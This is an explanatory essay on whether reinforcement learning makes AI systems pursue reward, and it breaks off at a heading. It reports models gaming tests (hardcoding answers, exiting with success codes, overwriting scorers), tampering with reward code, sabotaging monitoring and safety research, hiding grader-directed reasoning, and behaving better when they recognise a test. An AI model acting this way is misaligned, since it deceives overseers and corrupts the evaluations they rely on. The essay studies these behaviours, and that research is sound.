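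They imagine a box that displays a number for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as reward. Everything the agent has seen fits two hypotheses, that its reward depends on the number on the box or that it depends on the number in front of the camera. The agent has a reason to find out which is right, and it can easily test this by holding up a card with a 1 on it. If its reward rises, it has learned that reward depends on the number in front of the camera. The agent's best plan is then to keep a high number there forever and stop anyone from interfering, which could take all the resources it can get.

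This argument needs several assumptions, including that the agent isn't strongly biased against the camera hypothesis and that it could win a conflict with people. But the argument uses "reward" to mean the agent's objective throughout. Applying the argument to a network trained by policy gradient requires the further premise that such training produces networks that plan to get reward. The two-number policy shows that this premise isn't true by definition.

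### Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Bengio

In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Turner describes a passage by Bostrom as nonsense. Bostrom wrote that reinforcement learning methods "typically involve creating a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal". He concluded that as such systems become more intelligent, they will tend towards wireheading, which means seizing control of the signal instead of doing the task.

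The passage looks like the fallacy when read without Bostrom's description of the systems he had in mind. Those systems gradually build up an evaluation function, like a backgammon program that learns to estimate how good each position is. A program that picks moves by such estimates is choosing by predicted reward. Bostrom wrote that such a system learns better estimates of the means, while its final goal, "insofar as" it has one, is always to maximize future reward.

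That argument is reasonable for planners that predict reward accurately, but Bostrom wrongly extends it to any reinforcement agent with a sophisticated model of the world. A policy can have such a model without using it to predict reward. Even an evaluation function can differ from the actual reward, because a program learns it from situations it has been in. The CoinRun critic's estimates, for instance, tracked the end of the level rather than the coin. A program that has never seized its reward signal would have to extrapolate to estimate the value of doing so.

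A commenter who had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI described Bostrom's mistake differently, as confusing a policy that is optimized for reward with one that is optimal for it. An agent can get more reward by seizing the reward signal than by doing the task, so seizing it is optimal, but training doesn't have to find the optimum. The commenter added that the confusion was understandable, because the most impressive systems of the mid-2010s did contain a part that searched for actions with high estimated value.

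A later reviewer of *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* defended Bostrom. If a system would be misaligned when its learning works perfectly, the reviewer argued, we shouldn't hope that imperfect learning will happen to make it aligned while leaving it capable. The reviewer compared this to expecting a rocket to reach the moon because of the errors in our equations. This is a good reason not to treat Turner's conclusion as a proof of safety. But the comparison assumes that training would produce the reward-seizing policy if not for small errors. If the system never gets a chance to seize the reward signal during training, the policies that training produces may all be ways of doing the task.

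Turner also objected to Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published as *AGI Ruin*. Yudkowsky explicitly rejects the fallacy there, writing that training on an exact loss function "doesn't thereby create an explicit internal representation of the loss function" for the AI to pursue in new environments. His point about reward is conditional. He argues that even if an AI did end up wanting only a high reward signal, it would kill people, because deceiving or replacing its operators would also keep the signal high.

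In a weaker item on the list, Yudkowsky claims that nobody knows how to use losses and rewards to make a system care about particular things in the world rather than its own sense data and reward. Turner replied that nobody knows how to make a system care about its sense data and reward either. Turner is right that the update equation favours neither. Yudkowsky concedes that humans came to care partly about the world outside them, so he needs a further reason to expect that AI systems won't.

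The case of Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is harder to judge. According to Turner, Bengio told an alignment workshop that trained policies would by default maximize reward outside their training conditions. Someone suggested that Bengio had only meant that training looks for policies that do this. Turner was fairly sure Bengio had meant the policies themselves, but reported that Bengio later seemed to back down.

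*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which Bengio wrote with Cohen and others, states his view more clearly. It treats reward tampering as a kind of goal misgeneralization, so its claim is about what training leads to, not what the word "reward" means. The paper says the AI "learns that it could get much higher rewards if it tampered" with the reward mechanism. But learning this changes what the AI does only if it already wants reward. A non-smoker who finds out where to get free cigarettes doesn't go and collect them. The paper compares the AI to a bear that does tricks for a trainer. This comparison makes the missing premise easy to overlook, because trainers choose treats that animals wanted before training, while the AI had no such prior desire for reward, which is a number in an update equation.

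### Whether anyone relied on the definition

Several researchers told Turner that he was correcting a mistake few people made. Ngo thought parts of the essay attacked a straw man. Evan Hubinger replied that the 2019 paper on mesa-optimization had stated explicitly that nobody knew how to produce an agent that optimizes a specified reward function. He added that most serious alignment researchers understood this by 2022. Hubinger's co-author Chris van Merwijk thought the paper already contained the essay's basic point.

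Turner had some evidence that people made this mistake. He had made it himself while doing a PhD on reinforcement learning theory. He also reported that a senior researcher had made it when asked privately what a particular training setup would produce, and had acknowledged it. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, said that he often had to explain the point too. In his experience, people understood it when asked but hadn't applied it to the rest of their reasoning.

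One of Turner's examples was "Reward is enough", a 2021 paper by Sutton and other prominent researchers, which he called obviously wrong. Ngo pointed out that its main claim, that maximizing reward is enough to drive intelligent behaviour, could be true whether or not the resulting agent wants reward. Turner reread the paper, admitted that he had misunderstood part of it, and provisionally withdrew the criticism.

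At least one writer did rely on the definition, but Turner's suspicion of all earlier reasoning about reward was too broad. Each argument has to be checked separately. Of the three people he named, only Bostrom clearly made the mistake in print.

### Three claims in one essay

The 2022 essay set out two main claims. Turner later said that he should have listed a third, which he had made throughout.

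| Claim | Kind | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward is not a trained agent's target by definition | Conceptual | A proof that every policy trained on reward must pursue it |
| In realistic training, reward functions don't represent goals | Mostly conceptual | Showing that treating them as goals predicts what training produces |
| Trained systems won't mainly pursue reward | Empirical | A trained system that reliably chooses reward over its task |

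The two-number policy establishes the claim about definitions but doesn't support the empirical claim, because something that isn't true by definition can still be true of nearly every system people build.

The claim about reward functions rests on how they differ from utility functions. Adding 10 to every outcome's utility changes nothing, because the decision-maker still prefers the same outcomes. Adding 10 to both rewards in the earlier example makes them 11 for A and 10 for B. If the policy then happens to try B first, the update raises the probability of B from 0.5 to 0.993, although B is the worse choice. The average update over both possible first choices is unchanged, but a single unlucky choice can now almost determine the policy's behaviour. Practical methods subtract a baseline from the reward to prevent this, which would seem unnecessary to someone who thinks of reward only as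 a ranking of outcomes.

Turner uses the example of dog training. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. The trainer doesn't care about lifted paws, and gives the treat because of what it will lead the dog to do later.

Part of this disagreement is about words. Van Merwijk asked why it matters whether we call the reward function an objective, if everyone agrees that it affects behaviour only through updates to the model. Hubinger added that people often write reward functions to express what they want. Ngo made a more practical objection, that rewarding an agent for lying will tend to make it less honest, so improving what we reward is one of the best tools we have. Turner agreed about the obvious cases but doubted that anyone knew enough about how rewards shape a network's thinking to say which subtler changes to rewards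 were improvements.

### Why Turner expected other goals

To make the empirical claim, Turner had to define what he was denying. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and also reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. A person who would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza, over the pizza without the pleasure, meets this definition with respect to pizza. The definition is about behaviour, and Turner says an agent can meet it without representing reward or searching for ways to get it.

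Turner's main argument concerns what happens inside a network when reward arrives. Suppose a robot learns to put away rubbish because a person presses a button each time it succeeds. Its network is processing rubbish, bins and how to grip things as it works, so the updates triggered by the button strengthen those computations. Later the robot comes to understand that the button causes the updates. Turner asks why it would then want to press the button, since its training has never strengthened a computation about getting updates. He calls reward a "cognition-updater" here to avoid the associations of the usual word, and the change does make the question sound different.

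A common objection is that training selects for high reward, so it should produce agents that care about reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that reliably accompanies reward. For example, if a robot is rewarded for reaching a target that is always the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. He also cites evolution, which selected for genetic fitness without producing humans who care mainly about it.

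Some theorems guarantee that certain learning methods will find the policy with the most reward. Turner points out that if these theorems applied to people, anyone's brain could force them to cross the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug they had never tried. The guarantees depend on thorough exploration, and a real agent that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself.

Exploration matters a great deal, though. Suppose our policy had a third option, pressing its own reward button, which gave a reward of 100 but which it initially chose only about once in a million choices. The first press would add about 50 to that option's number, and the policy would almost always choose it from then on. Practical methods limit the size of each update, so they would need several presses. One commenter argued more generally that training will strongly reinforce any successful tampering that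 occurs. Turner's answer was to keep the button away from the AI until it can understand what pressing it would do.

His definition doesn't quite match his argument. It covers any agent that reliably chooses reward over its task, but he argues that thoughts about reward won't become a network's main motive. An agent that pressed the button by accident and picked up the habit would fit the definition without having any such thoughts. So the argument about rubbish rules out reward optimizers in his sense only if the button is out of reach during training.

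Turner also expected an intelligent robot to avoid the button deliberately. If it cares about putting rubbish away and foresees that pressing the button would make it care about the button instead, it has a reason not to press it. This assumes the robot already cares about the task and plans ahead to protect what it cares about. An AI can be dangerous without wanting reward. Quintin Pope, whom Turner credits with helping him reach the idea, remarked that an AI like this robot would probably still want control of the button so that nobody could change its values.

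### Gwern's two objections

Turner added a note in 2023 that limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy without planning through a model of the environment. The writer Gwern Branwen thought this left out too much. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, chooses moves by tree search, which with enough time converges on the true outcome of every line of play. Gwern described such programs giving up pieces or territory to make a win safer when they were already ahead, because the search counted only wins, not margins. In his view, the network is only a shortcut for the search, and the whole system directly optimizes reward.

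Turner replied that most of AlphaZero's skill lies in its network, which plays very well without the search. He thought such a network might have learned to pursue something that had correlated with reward in the past, such as winning.

Each of them is right about a different meaning of "reward". In AlphaZero's search, reward is the result of a finished game under the rules. If someone changed the rules so that the loser got the point, a long enough search would select moves that lead to a loss, which supports Gwern. But the search covers only board positions. It can't represent the computer that stores the result, so it can't find a plan to change the stored number. AlphaZero is therefore good evidence that systems can optimize a reward function they have been given, but it doesn't show whether they would tamper with a reward signal.

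Gwern's other objection is that model-free training can itself produce a network that adapts to reward without further parameter updates. Suppose a machine has two levers, and the left one gives a reward of 1 while the right one gives nothing. A simple network with no memory learns to pull the left lever. If the levers are then swapped, it keeps pulling left until many more updates have changed its behavior. A recurrent network can be trained with the same policy-gradient method, but it receives its past rewards as input, and the levers are swapped from time to time during training. After a swap, it might pull the wrong lever five times and then switch, although its parameters haven't changed.

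Training would favour this. If the levers swap every 100 pulls, always pulling left earns reward 50 percent of the time, while switching after five failures earns it about 95 percent of the time. Gwern concluded that a network may optimize reward even if its training algorithm has no concept of reward. Another commenter went further and argued that only a lack of capability separates being trained to get reward from being motivated to get it, because stronger agents will do better if they learn procedures that adapt to whatever increases reward.

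The example refutes the general claim that model-free training can't produce something that optimizes reward, though Turner had left open that it could. It also suggests that this will happen when the network can observe its reward and the way to get it keeps changing. But it doesn't show that the network would choose reward over its task, because the task is to pull the lever that gives reward. Gwern himself notes that a one-line rule, which stays with a lever while it gives reward and otherwise switches, could do the same job. To know whether the network follows the reward or the task, we would need a case where they require different actions.

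### Selection by researchers

The people who invent training algorithms might be trying to produce reward maximizers, even if the algorithms themselves aren't directed at producing them. One critic of Turner's essay pointed out that researchers try many methods and keep the ones that earn high reward across many environments. His example was Dreamer, which learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on imagined experience. He predicted that a maze network trained with Dreamer would behave more like a true maximizer of cheese than the network Langosco and colleagues trained, because they had only wanted one good enough to study.

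This is plausible, but it supports the conclusion that researchers select for policies that find cheese. Researchers see scores, and in their tests high scores correlate with finding the cheese in many different mazes, so they favour methods whose policies still find it when the maze changes. Turner's point about red objects applies to researchers as much as to gradient descent. Researchers would select for tampering only if they failed to notice it in their results. Tampering is easier to miss in modern coding tasks than in mazes, since a model may be able to edit the tests that grade its work.

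### The same puzzle about people

Turner regarded people as the strongest evidence against his claim. Human brains seem to learn partly by reinforcement, and some people care a lot about pleasure for its own sake. He expected capable AI systems to care somewhat about reward, but more about other things.

Philosophers of mind face a similar difficulty, which *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) calls the puzzle of reward. Whatever serves as reward in people should be simple enough to be an innate signal that updates the brain, but it should also be what people ultimately try to achieve. If reward is the innate signal, then science and love are only means of triggering responses to things like food and sex, and the ideal life is to press a button that produces the signal. If reward is instead people's considered goals, we need to explain how they acquired those goals, which seems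 to require an earlier target to learn from.

De Font-Reaulx's solution is to give the two jobs to different things. He compares reward signals to signals from the retina, which change our estimate of how far away an object is. That estimate is about the object, not the retina. He proposes that a reward signal is likewise evidence about a hidden quantity, basic value, which the mind tries to estimate and pursue. When a mouse hears a sound and then gets cheese, the reward raises its estimate of what the sound is worth. An artificially produced reward signal is like an optical illusion, which we can discount once we know how it works.

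He concludes that a rational agent of this kind would not wirehead, because doing so would mean deceiving itself about its target. This conclusion follows from how he defines the agent. It would apply to a trained network only if training had given the network a target separate from the signal, and his account of people doesn't establish that. He also notes that learning fails if the signal is systematically misleading, as when sweetness is taken as a sign of healthy food. An agent trained on such a signal might refuse to wirehead and still learn the wrong idea of what is valuable.

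### Models that have read about reward

Turner has since withdrawn one of his arguments. In 2022 he reasoned that wanting reward could become an agent's main goal only if it developed early in training, before other goals had taken hold. He argued that an agent wouldn't know at that stage that reward existed, so it would have no thoughts about reward for the updates to strengthen. He saw no more reason to expect a robot that put rubbish away in a blue room to think about reward than to think about making the walls blue.

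By the time reinforcement learning begins, however, a language model has already learned from text what reward is, how developers train AI systems, and what people expect AI systems to want. It can therefore think from the first step about how its work will be scored, and if such thinking helps it score well, training will reinforce that thinking. Turner mentioned in the original essay that he hadn't analysed this case. By 2025 he considered reward optimization more likely than he had in 2022, partly because language models start with this knowledge. He also thought that a model trained on many stories about reward-seeking AIs might act like one.

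The withdrawal removes a reason to think that reward-seeking won't arise, but doesn't show that it will. Thoughts about how to fix a program also help a model fix it, so the updates strengthen those too. Another remark in the 2022 essay may matter more. If an agent trains on many different tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, each task strengthens its own skills, but thinking about reward could help with all of them. Turner noted that training would select just as hard for agents that simply do each task. Still, prior knowledge of reward combined with very varied training is a much better reason to expect reward-seeking than the textbook definition, and developers train language models this way today.

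Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't turn a system into a reward optimizer unless someone instructs or trains it to be one. He has said that a published result would prove him wrong if such a system chose a higher reward signal over completing its task more than 70 percent of the time, across varied tasks, and also tried to influence the signal itself. Finding an unintended way to pass a test, which people often call reward hacking, would not count. A model that follows what it believes its grader wants, a behavior researchers began to measure in 2026, would not count either unless it also tried to influence the signal.

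## Two behaviours called reward hacking

Turner argues that people use "reward hacking" both for pursuing the reward signal itself and for finding unintended solutions that happen to score well. He therefore doesn't count most reports of language models "reward hacking" as evidence against his prediction. The reports seem to refute it because the term suggests that a model wants the reward.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses "reward hacking" for both behaviours. It describes an office-cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any messes. The robot could close its eyes and never clean anything. If it instead earned reward for each mess it cleaned up, it could make more messes. Both examples are specification gaming, because the reward function works as written and the robot scores well in a way nobody wanted.

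The same list includes a different problem, reward tampering, in which a capable agent could interfere with the physical parts that calculate its reward, such as a sensor or a set of transistors. For example, a program that plays a board game might alter the sensor that counts the score and award itself points regardless of what happens on the board. The paper calls this wireheading and describes reward hacking as a generalization of it.

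Amodei and colleagues sort their examples by what goes wrong with the reward function, not by what the agent is trying to achieve. But they write as though the agent always wants reward. They say, for example, that exploiting a bug in the reward function is, from the agent's point of view, "a valid strategy like any other for achieving reward". This assumption does little harm in a paper about designing better reward functions, but it gives the agent the same motive in every example.

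*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal definition that doesn't refer to the system's motives. It compares a proxy reward, which developers use in training, with the true reward, which measures what they want. The proxy is unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. Suppose a room contains ten messes, and a cleaning robot gets one point for each mess it can no longer see. If it cleans six of them, it scores 6 on both rewards. If it covers its camera instead, it scores 10 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward. The proxy is hackable because switching from cleaning to covering the camera raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one.

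### From hacking a reward to wanting it

Turner disputes this inference: models reward hack, and anything that hacks its reward is after reward, so reward is what models want. Some people do argue this way. In one online exchange, a commenter wrote that Claude reward hacks because reward is what language models optimize.

If "reward hacking" means specification gaming, there is plenty of evidence that models do it, but this gives no reason to think that they are seeking reward. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero 2026) describes how several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI attributed this to a reward model meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality, which had given higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures, so training reinforced them. The models were exploiting a flaw in their reward, but it would be odd to conclude that they mentioned goblins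 in order to get reward.

If "reward hacking" instead means acting for the sake of the reward signal, then any system that does it seeks reward by definition. But showing that models do it requires evidence about their motives, which a count of how often they cheat doesn't provide.

Turner nearly made the mistake himself when he drafted a post conceding that some predictions in his 2022 essay had been wrong. He then remembered that the essay had not been about specification gaming. He thinks that if people had said "models game specifications a lot", nobody would have seen a conflict with the essay.

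A model's written reasoning doesn't settle the question either. Turner gives four explanations for a sentence like "To get higher reward, I should do X". The model might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating what it has read about how AIs think. It might also want reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake, which is the only one of the four explanations he had argued against.

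It helps to separate what a model does from why it does it:

| Motive | Exploits the task or its tests | Changes how the reward is calculated or stored |
|---|---|---|
| To get reward | Hardcodes the answers because it expects the grader to accept them | Replaces the stored reward with the largest possible number |
| Something else | Hardcodes the answers because training reinforced that trick | Takes control of the reward so that training can't change its goals |

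Researchers can often tell which column a case belongs in by reading the code the model wrote, but identifying the row is much harder. That difficulty also limits what Turner can infer when models don't tamper, since a model could pursue reward without tampering with the system that calculates it. He acknowledged this and said that experiments had not yet tested for that kind of reward optimization.

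### How often models game specifications

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes some of the clearest cases. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Instead, o3 wrote code that searched the running test program for the correct answer, which the tests had already calculated, and returned it. The code also switched off a step the tests needed to measure its speed.

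An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of its runs on one large set of METR's tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on another set, RE-Bench, where the model cheated in every run of one task. METR suggests that cheating may have been more common on RE-Bench because its tasks let the model see the whole scoring function, though they may also have been harder.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain most of this. METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the graphics program followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On another task, METR ran o3 20 times with each of several prompts. o3 planned to cheat in 80 percent of runs with the original prompt, 80 percent when asked not to cheat, and 95 percent when asked to use methods the designer had probably intended.

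But this cheating could not have earned o3 any reward, because a model gets none for its scores on METR's evaluations, as METR notes in a footnote. METR infers that o3 learned to cheat during training, when cheating did earn reward, and carried the behaviour over. On this account, reward acted as a multiplier during training, as it did for the two-action policy in the previous section.

That history is likely, but the evaluations don't prove it. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* points out that models can learn cheating in other ways, such as from training documents that describe it. Well-designed training might also teach a persistence that turns into cheating when a task is too hard. Conversely, a flawed reward can teach flattery, which isn't cheating on any task the user has set. The post therefore suggests using "reward hacking" only for exploiting a flawed reward in training,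 and "task gaming" for cheating on a task that the prompt describes.

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) studied the effect of training more directly. They built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something unintended. In one, a customer service agent had to send every customer a link to rate the conversation, but could game the ratings by not sending it to angry customers. Every leading model they tested gamed the score at least some of the time in most of the settings.

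They also compared four pairs of open models. The second model in each pair was the first with further training that included reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The second model always gamed more, by 32 to 170 percent. On average, the rate rose by 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others. Much of the models' training was on mathematics and code, so this pattern suggests that they learned particular strategies there rather than a general tendency to seek high scores, which should have raised the rates more evenly. Some of the increase may just reflect ability, because the earlier models had more trouble with the complicated tasks and so had fewer chances to cheat.

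Newer models vary widely in how often they cheat. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most would not admit it. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, writes that in December the safety firm Gray Swan reported cheating rates of 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

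"Reward hacking" has a still broader meaning in Gray Swan's figures. It covers both fooling the scoring system and crossing boundaries, as when an agent freeing up disk space deleted a file another team was using. A high rate could therefore come from carelessness.

Low rates of cheating are also hard to interpret. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of runs in one environment. The rate fell to 7 percent when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same opening lowered the previous version's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. These are tentative results from a couple of days' work, but they suggest that a model can score well on a test for cheating partly by recognizing the test.

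### Tampering with the reward itself

The best-known experiment on tampering is Anthropic's "Sycophancy to Subterfuge" (2024), which trained a version of Claude on a series of tasks that the model could game. The first rewarded flattery, and later ones rewarded more blatant cheating, such as altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. The researchers then gave the model access to code presented as calculating its reward. The model rewrote that code in well under 1 percent of about 33,000 trials.

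Turner thinks this result is what he predicted, especially since the reward function was obviously broken, but Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite the study as evidence that reinforcing some hacks can lead to worse ones. The two readings are compatible. Tampering can emerge from training on milder cheating, but a model that tampers this rarely falls far short of Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, which reliably chooses reward over its task.

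The boundary between the two behaviours is less clear in coding tasks. In one of METR's examples, o3 replaced the function that evaluated its work with one that always gave a perfect score. That looks like altering the sensor in the board game, even though no reward depended on the score. A commenter asked Turner about a similar case, in which a model overwrote a timer so that its program seemed to take no time. Another commenter answered that a timer is like a camera, because it supplies information to the reward function but isn't part of it, though he accepted that some cases would be borderline.

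Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, came across such a case when they trained two open models, GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks with many different loopholes. In some tasks, the reward depended on whether a test command reported success. GPT-OSS-120b learned to replace the program that ran these commands with a dummy that always reported success. When the reward is just the test result, faking one also fakes the other, so this behaviour can't show which of them the model was aiming at, and training would have reinforced it either way.

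A better clue is whether such a model looks for its reward in unfamiliar places. In a new maze task, the trained models could search the computer for the file containing the reward function. They exploited it the few times they found it, but they often didn't look very hard. Yudelson and Ivanov concluded that the models had learned a "toolkit" of tricks and a slight inclination to use them. They thought a general drive for reward would have produced more even results across tasks, although they allowed that longer or better-tuned training might have produced such a drive.

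### Wider misbehaviour after learning to cheat

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study in which learning to cheat seemed to change a model much more broadly. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes the experiment and repeats it with open models. The Anthropic researchers told a model about ways to cheat on coding tests, either through its prompt or through training on invented documents. They then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training, where the cheats worked. One cheat ended the program with a success code before the tests could run. Another returned an object that counted as equal to anything the tests compared it with.

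After the model learned to cheat, it also misbehaved on tests unrelated to those cheats. It deceived people, disrupted monitoring, sabotaged safety research and cooperated with malicious users. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to Rogero, further training on human feedback removed the misbehaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

The study shows that rewarding one kind of bad behaviour can lead a model to behave badly in very different ways. It is much weaker evidence that the model wanted reward. Wanting reward would explain why a model cheats on an unfamiliar test, but not why it helps a malicious user when doing so earns no score. A change in something like the model's character is a better explanation.

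One of the remedies supports the same conclusion. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it misbehaved much less elsewhere. Each cheat earned the same reward with or without that message, so the reward alone can't explain the difference. Perhaps the model learned to disobey without the message and to follow instructions with it. Rogero cautions that nobody understands well why the remedy works, and that later research has found gaps in it.

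The wider misbehaviour has also been hard to reproduce. Golechha and colleagues trained four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Most learned to cheat, but other misbehaviour was inconsistent. In one run, the smallest model misbehaved in 65 percent of trials on a test called Frame Colleague, but in 2.5 percent on a standard set of questions. For two of the four models, training on the invented documents increased misbehaviour before any reinforcement learning, which the Anthropic study had not found. Some of the misbehaviour may therefore come from training on documents about cheating rather than from rewards for cheating.

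Yudelson and Ivanov used no such documents, and their models showed essentially no misbehaviour beyond cheating. They tried to provoke it by telling the models during training that reward hacking was evil. The models briefly cheated less, then resumed, without getting worse in other ways. However, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found that another version of GPT-OSS-120b, which other researchers had trained to cheat, was much more responsive than the original to what it believed its grader wanted. A model can apparently become more responsive in this way without acquiring a bad character, and the Anthropic study didn't separate these two changes.

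### Whether the distinction matters in practice

Several people have replied to Turner that the distinction makes little difference, because both kinds of model try to get a high score and opportunities to overwrite the number itself should be rare. A deployed model usually has no reward signal to overwrite. One commenter said that by an AI "wanting reward" he only means that it does things which would make an untampered reward function give a high number.

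The reply is right that specification gaming isn't the harmless kind of reward hacking. A model can do serious damage in pursuit of a good result without caring about its reward signal. In July 2026, OpenAI models carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks. Rogero reports that they were apparently trying to cheat on tests they had been set.

But the absence of a signal after deployment is one of the places where the predictions differ. Three simplified models make this clearer:

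| Situation | Has learned some tricks | Wants the tests to pass | Wants reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| It knows that passing the tests will earn no reward | Cheats if the task resembles its training | Cheats if that is the easiest way to pass | Has no reason to cheat, or to do the task |
| It can set its own reward and skip the task | Ignores the chance, unless training taught that trick | Ignores the chance, because the tests would still fail | Takes the chance |
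| It believes the grader prefers an honest failure to a faked pass | May cheat out of habit | Cheats anyway | Admits failure |

Real models may mix these. A deployed model also often can't be sure that nobody is scoring it, and Højmark and colleagues count deployment monitors as graders too. A model that wanted reward might therefore behave well as long as it thought it might be observed. If it wanted reward only as a way to avoid modification, it could stop once graders could no longer influence it. Developers might also keep training models after release, which would bring back the reward signal.

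The two behaviours also need different remedies. Making tests harder to exploit generally reduces cheating and stops training from reinforcing the tricks. It does much less about a model that wants reward, because such a model would pass the improved tests honestly and get the same reward as a model that wanted to do the task, so training wouldn't penalize its motive. To tell those two models apart, researchers have to test them in situations where what the grader rewards conflicts with what the developers want, or where the models at least believe it does.

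## The 2026 experiment on whether models follow their grader

In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research published an experiment that creates this kind of conflict by changing what models believe about their grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. Højmark and colleagues taught models false information about what the grader rewards, then measured how much the models' behaviour changed to match.

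A model that serves its developer and one that serves its grader behave the same way as long as the developer and grader agree. The researchers therefore measure reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader's preferences.

### What models write about their graders

Models sometimes mention graders in their reasoning without being asked to. A shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from a version of OpenAI's o3. A user asked for a random odd number, but a stray-looking block of metadata indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4.

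The answer makes loose language less likely than it was among Turner's four explanations for such reasoning, because the model gave up what the user had asked for. But the answer doesn't distinguish between the other three. The model would have answered 4 if it wanted reward for its own sake, if it wanted reward as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification, or if it was acting out the part of a reward-seeking AI it had read about.

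Models can also act on beliefs about a grader without writing them down. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 wrote about graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent.

Telling a model in its prompt what the grader wants doesn't work well either, because capable models may recognize the test. In one transcript, a model said it should side with users because graders would reward that choice. Anyone who looked only at its answer would have counted it as loyal to users.

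### Changing one belief wasn't enough

Højmark and colleagues instead used synthetic document finetuning, which continues a model's training on invented documents that treat a false claim as true. They began with three choices of coding style that have no right answer: whether to build a Python list in a single expression, called a comprehension, or add the items one at a time in a loop; whether to use single or double quotation marks; and whether to handle errors or let the program stop.

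For each claim, the researchers generated about 4,600 documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers. One was a transcript of a staff meeting at which OpenAI's leadership insisted on double quotation marks. The documents described what somebody preferred but never showed an AI acting on that preference, because a model might simply have copied the behaviour.

At first the researchers changed one belief at a time in models they had trained to please a particular authority, so they knew what the answer should be. The models' coding style shifted by roughly the same amount whichever authority the documents described. The researchers could see why in the models' reasoning. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, had learned from the documents that European Union law favoured comprehensions. It concluded that leadership would want to comply with the law, so it used comprehensions.

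Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer. It would also affect a model that cared only about users, since such a model might reasonably guess that users like whatever the grader rewards. "The model does what the grader prefers" is therefore ambiguous, because the grader's preference might be the model's reason for acting or only evidence about what somebody else wants.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

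To rule out that second reading, the researchers gave two copies of each model opposite beliefs. One copy learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other learned the reverse. If the model serves users, the first copy should write loops and the second should write comprehensions. If it serves the grader, each copy should do the opposite.

Let $r_1$ be how often a copy uses a feature, such as comprehensions, if it has learned that the grader wants the feature and the other authority doesn't. Let $r_2$ be how often the copy with the opposite beliefs uses it. The measure that Højmark and colleagues use is

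$$\text{gap}=\ln\frac{r_1}{1-r_1}-\ln\frac{r_2}{1-r_2}$$

A positive gap means the model follows the grader. Each term is a log-odds, which gives more weight to changes near 0 or 100 percent, where a rate has little room to move. A rise from 50 to 59 percent adds 0.36 to the log-odds, whereas a rise from 90 to 99 percent adds 2.4. The researchers smooth the rates slightly so that a rate of exactly 0 or 100 percent doesn't produce an infinite value.

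Suppose, as a simplification, that a model's habits put its log-odds of using comprehensions at $b$, the documents about the grader move this by $g$ in the direction the grader prefers, and the documents about users move it by $d$ in the direction users prefer. The two copies then have log-odds of $b+g-d$ and $b-g+d$, so the gap between them is $2(g-d)$. The model's habits cancel out, as does anything else that affects both copies equally. But the gap measures the grader's influence relative to that of users, so it grows if the grader gains influence over the model or if users lose it.

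The researchers validated the method by training three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, every version favoured the authority it had been trained to please. The grader-pleasing version, for instance, favoured the grader over users by 81 percentage points. On the other three sets of tasks, the user-pleasing version still slightly favoured the grader on average, but less than the original model did.

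This confirms that the method can detect which authority a model serves when someone has deliberately trained that preference into it. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have produced only surface patterns. A preference that develops over a long training run might be harder to detect.

### Results from o3's training

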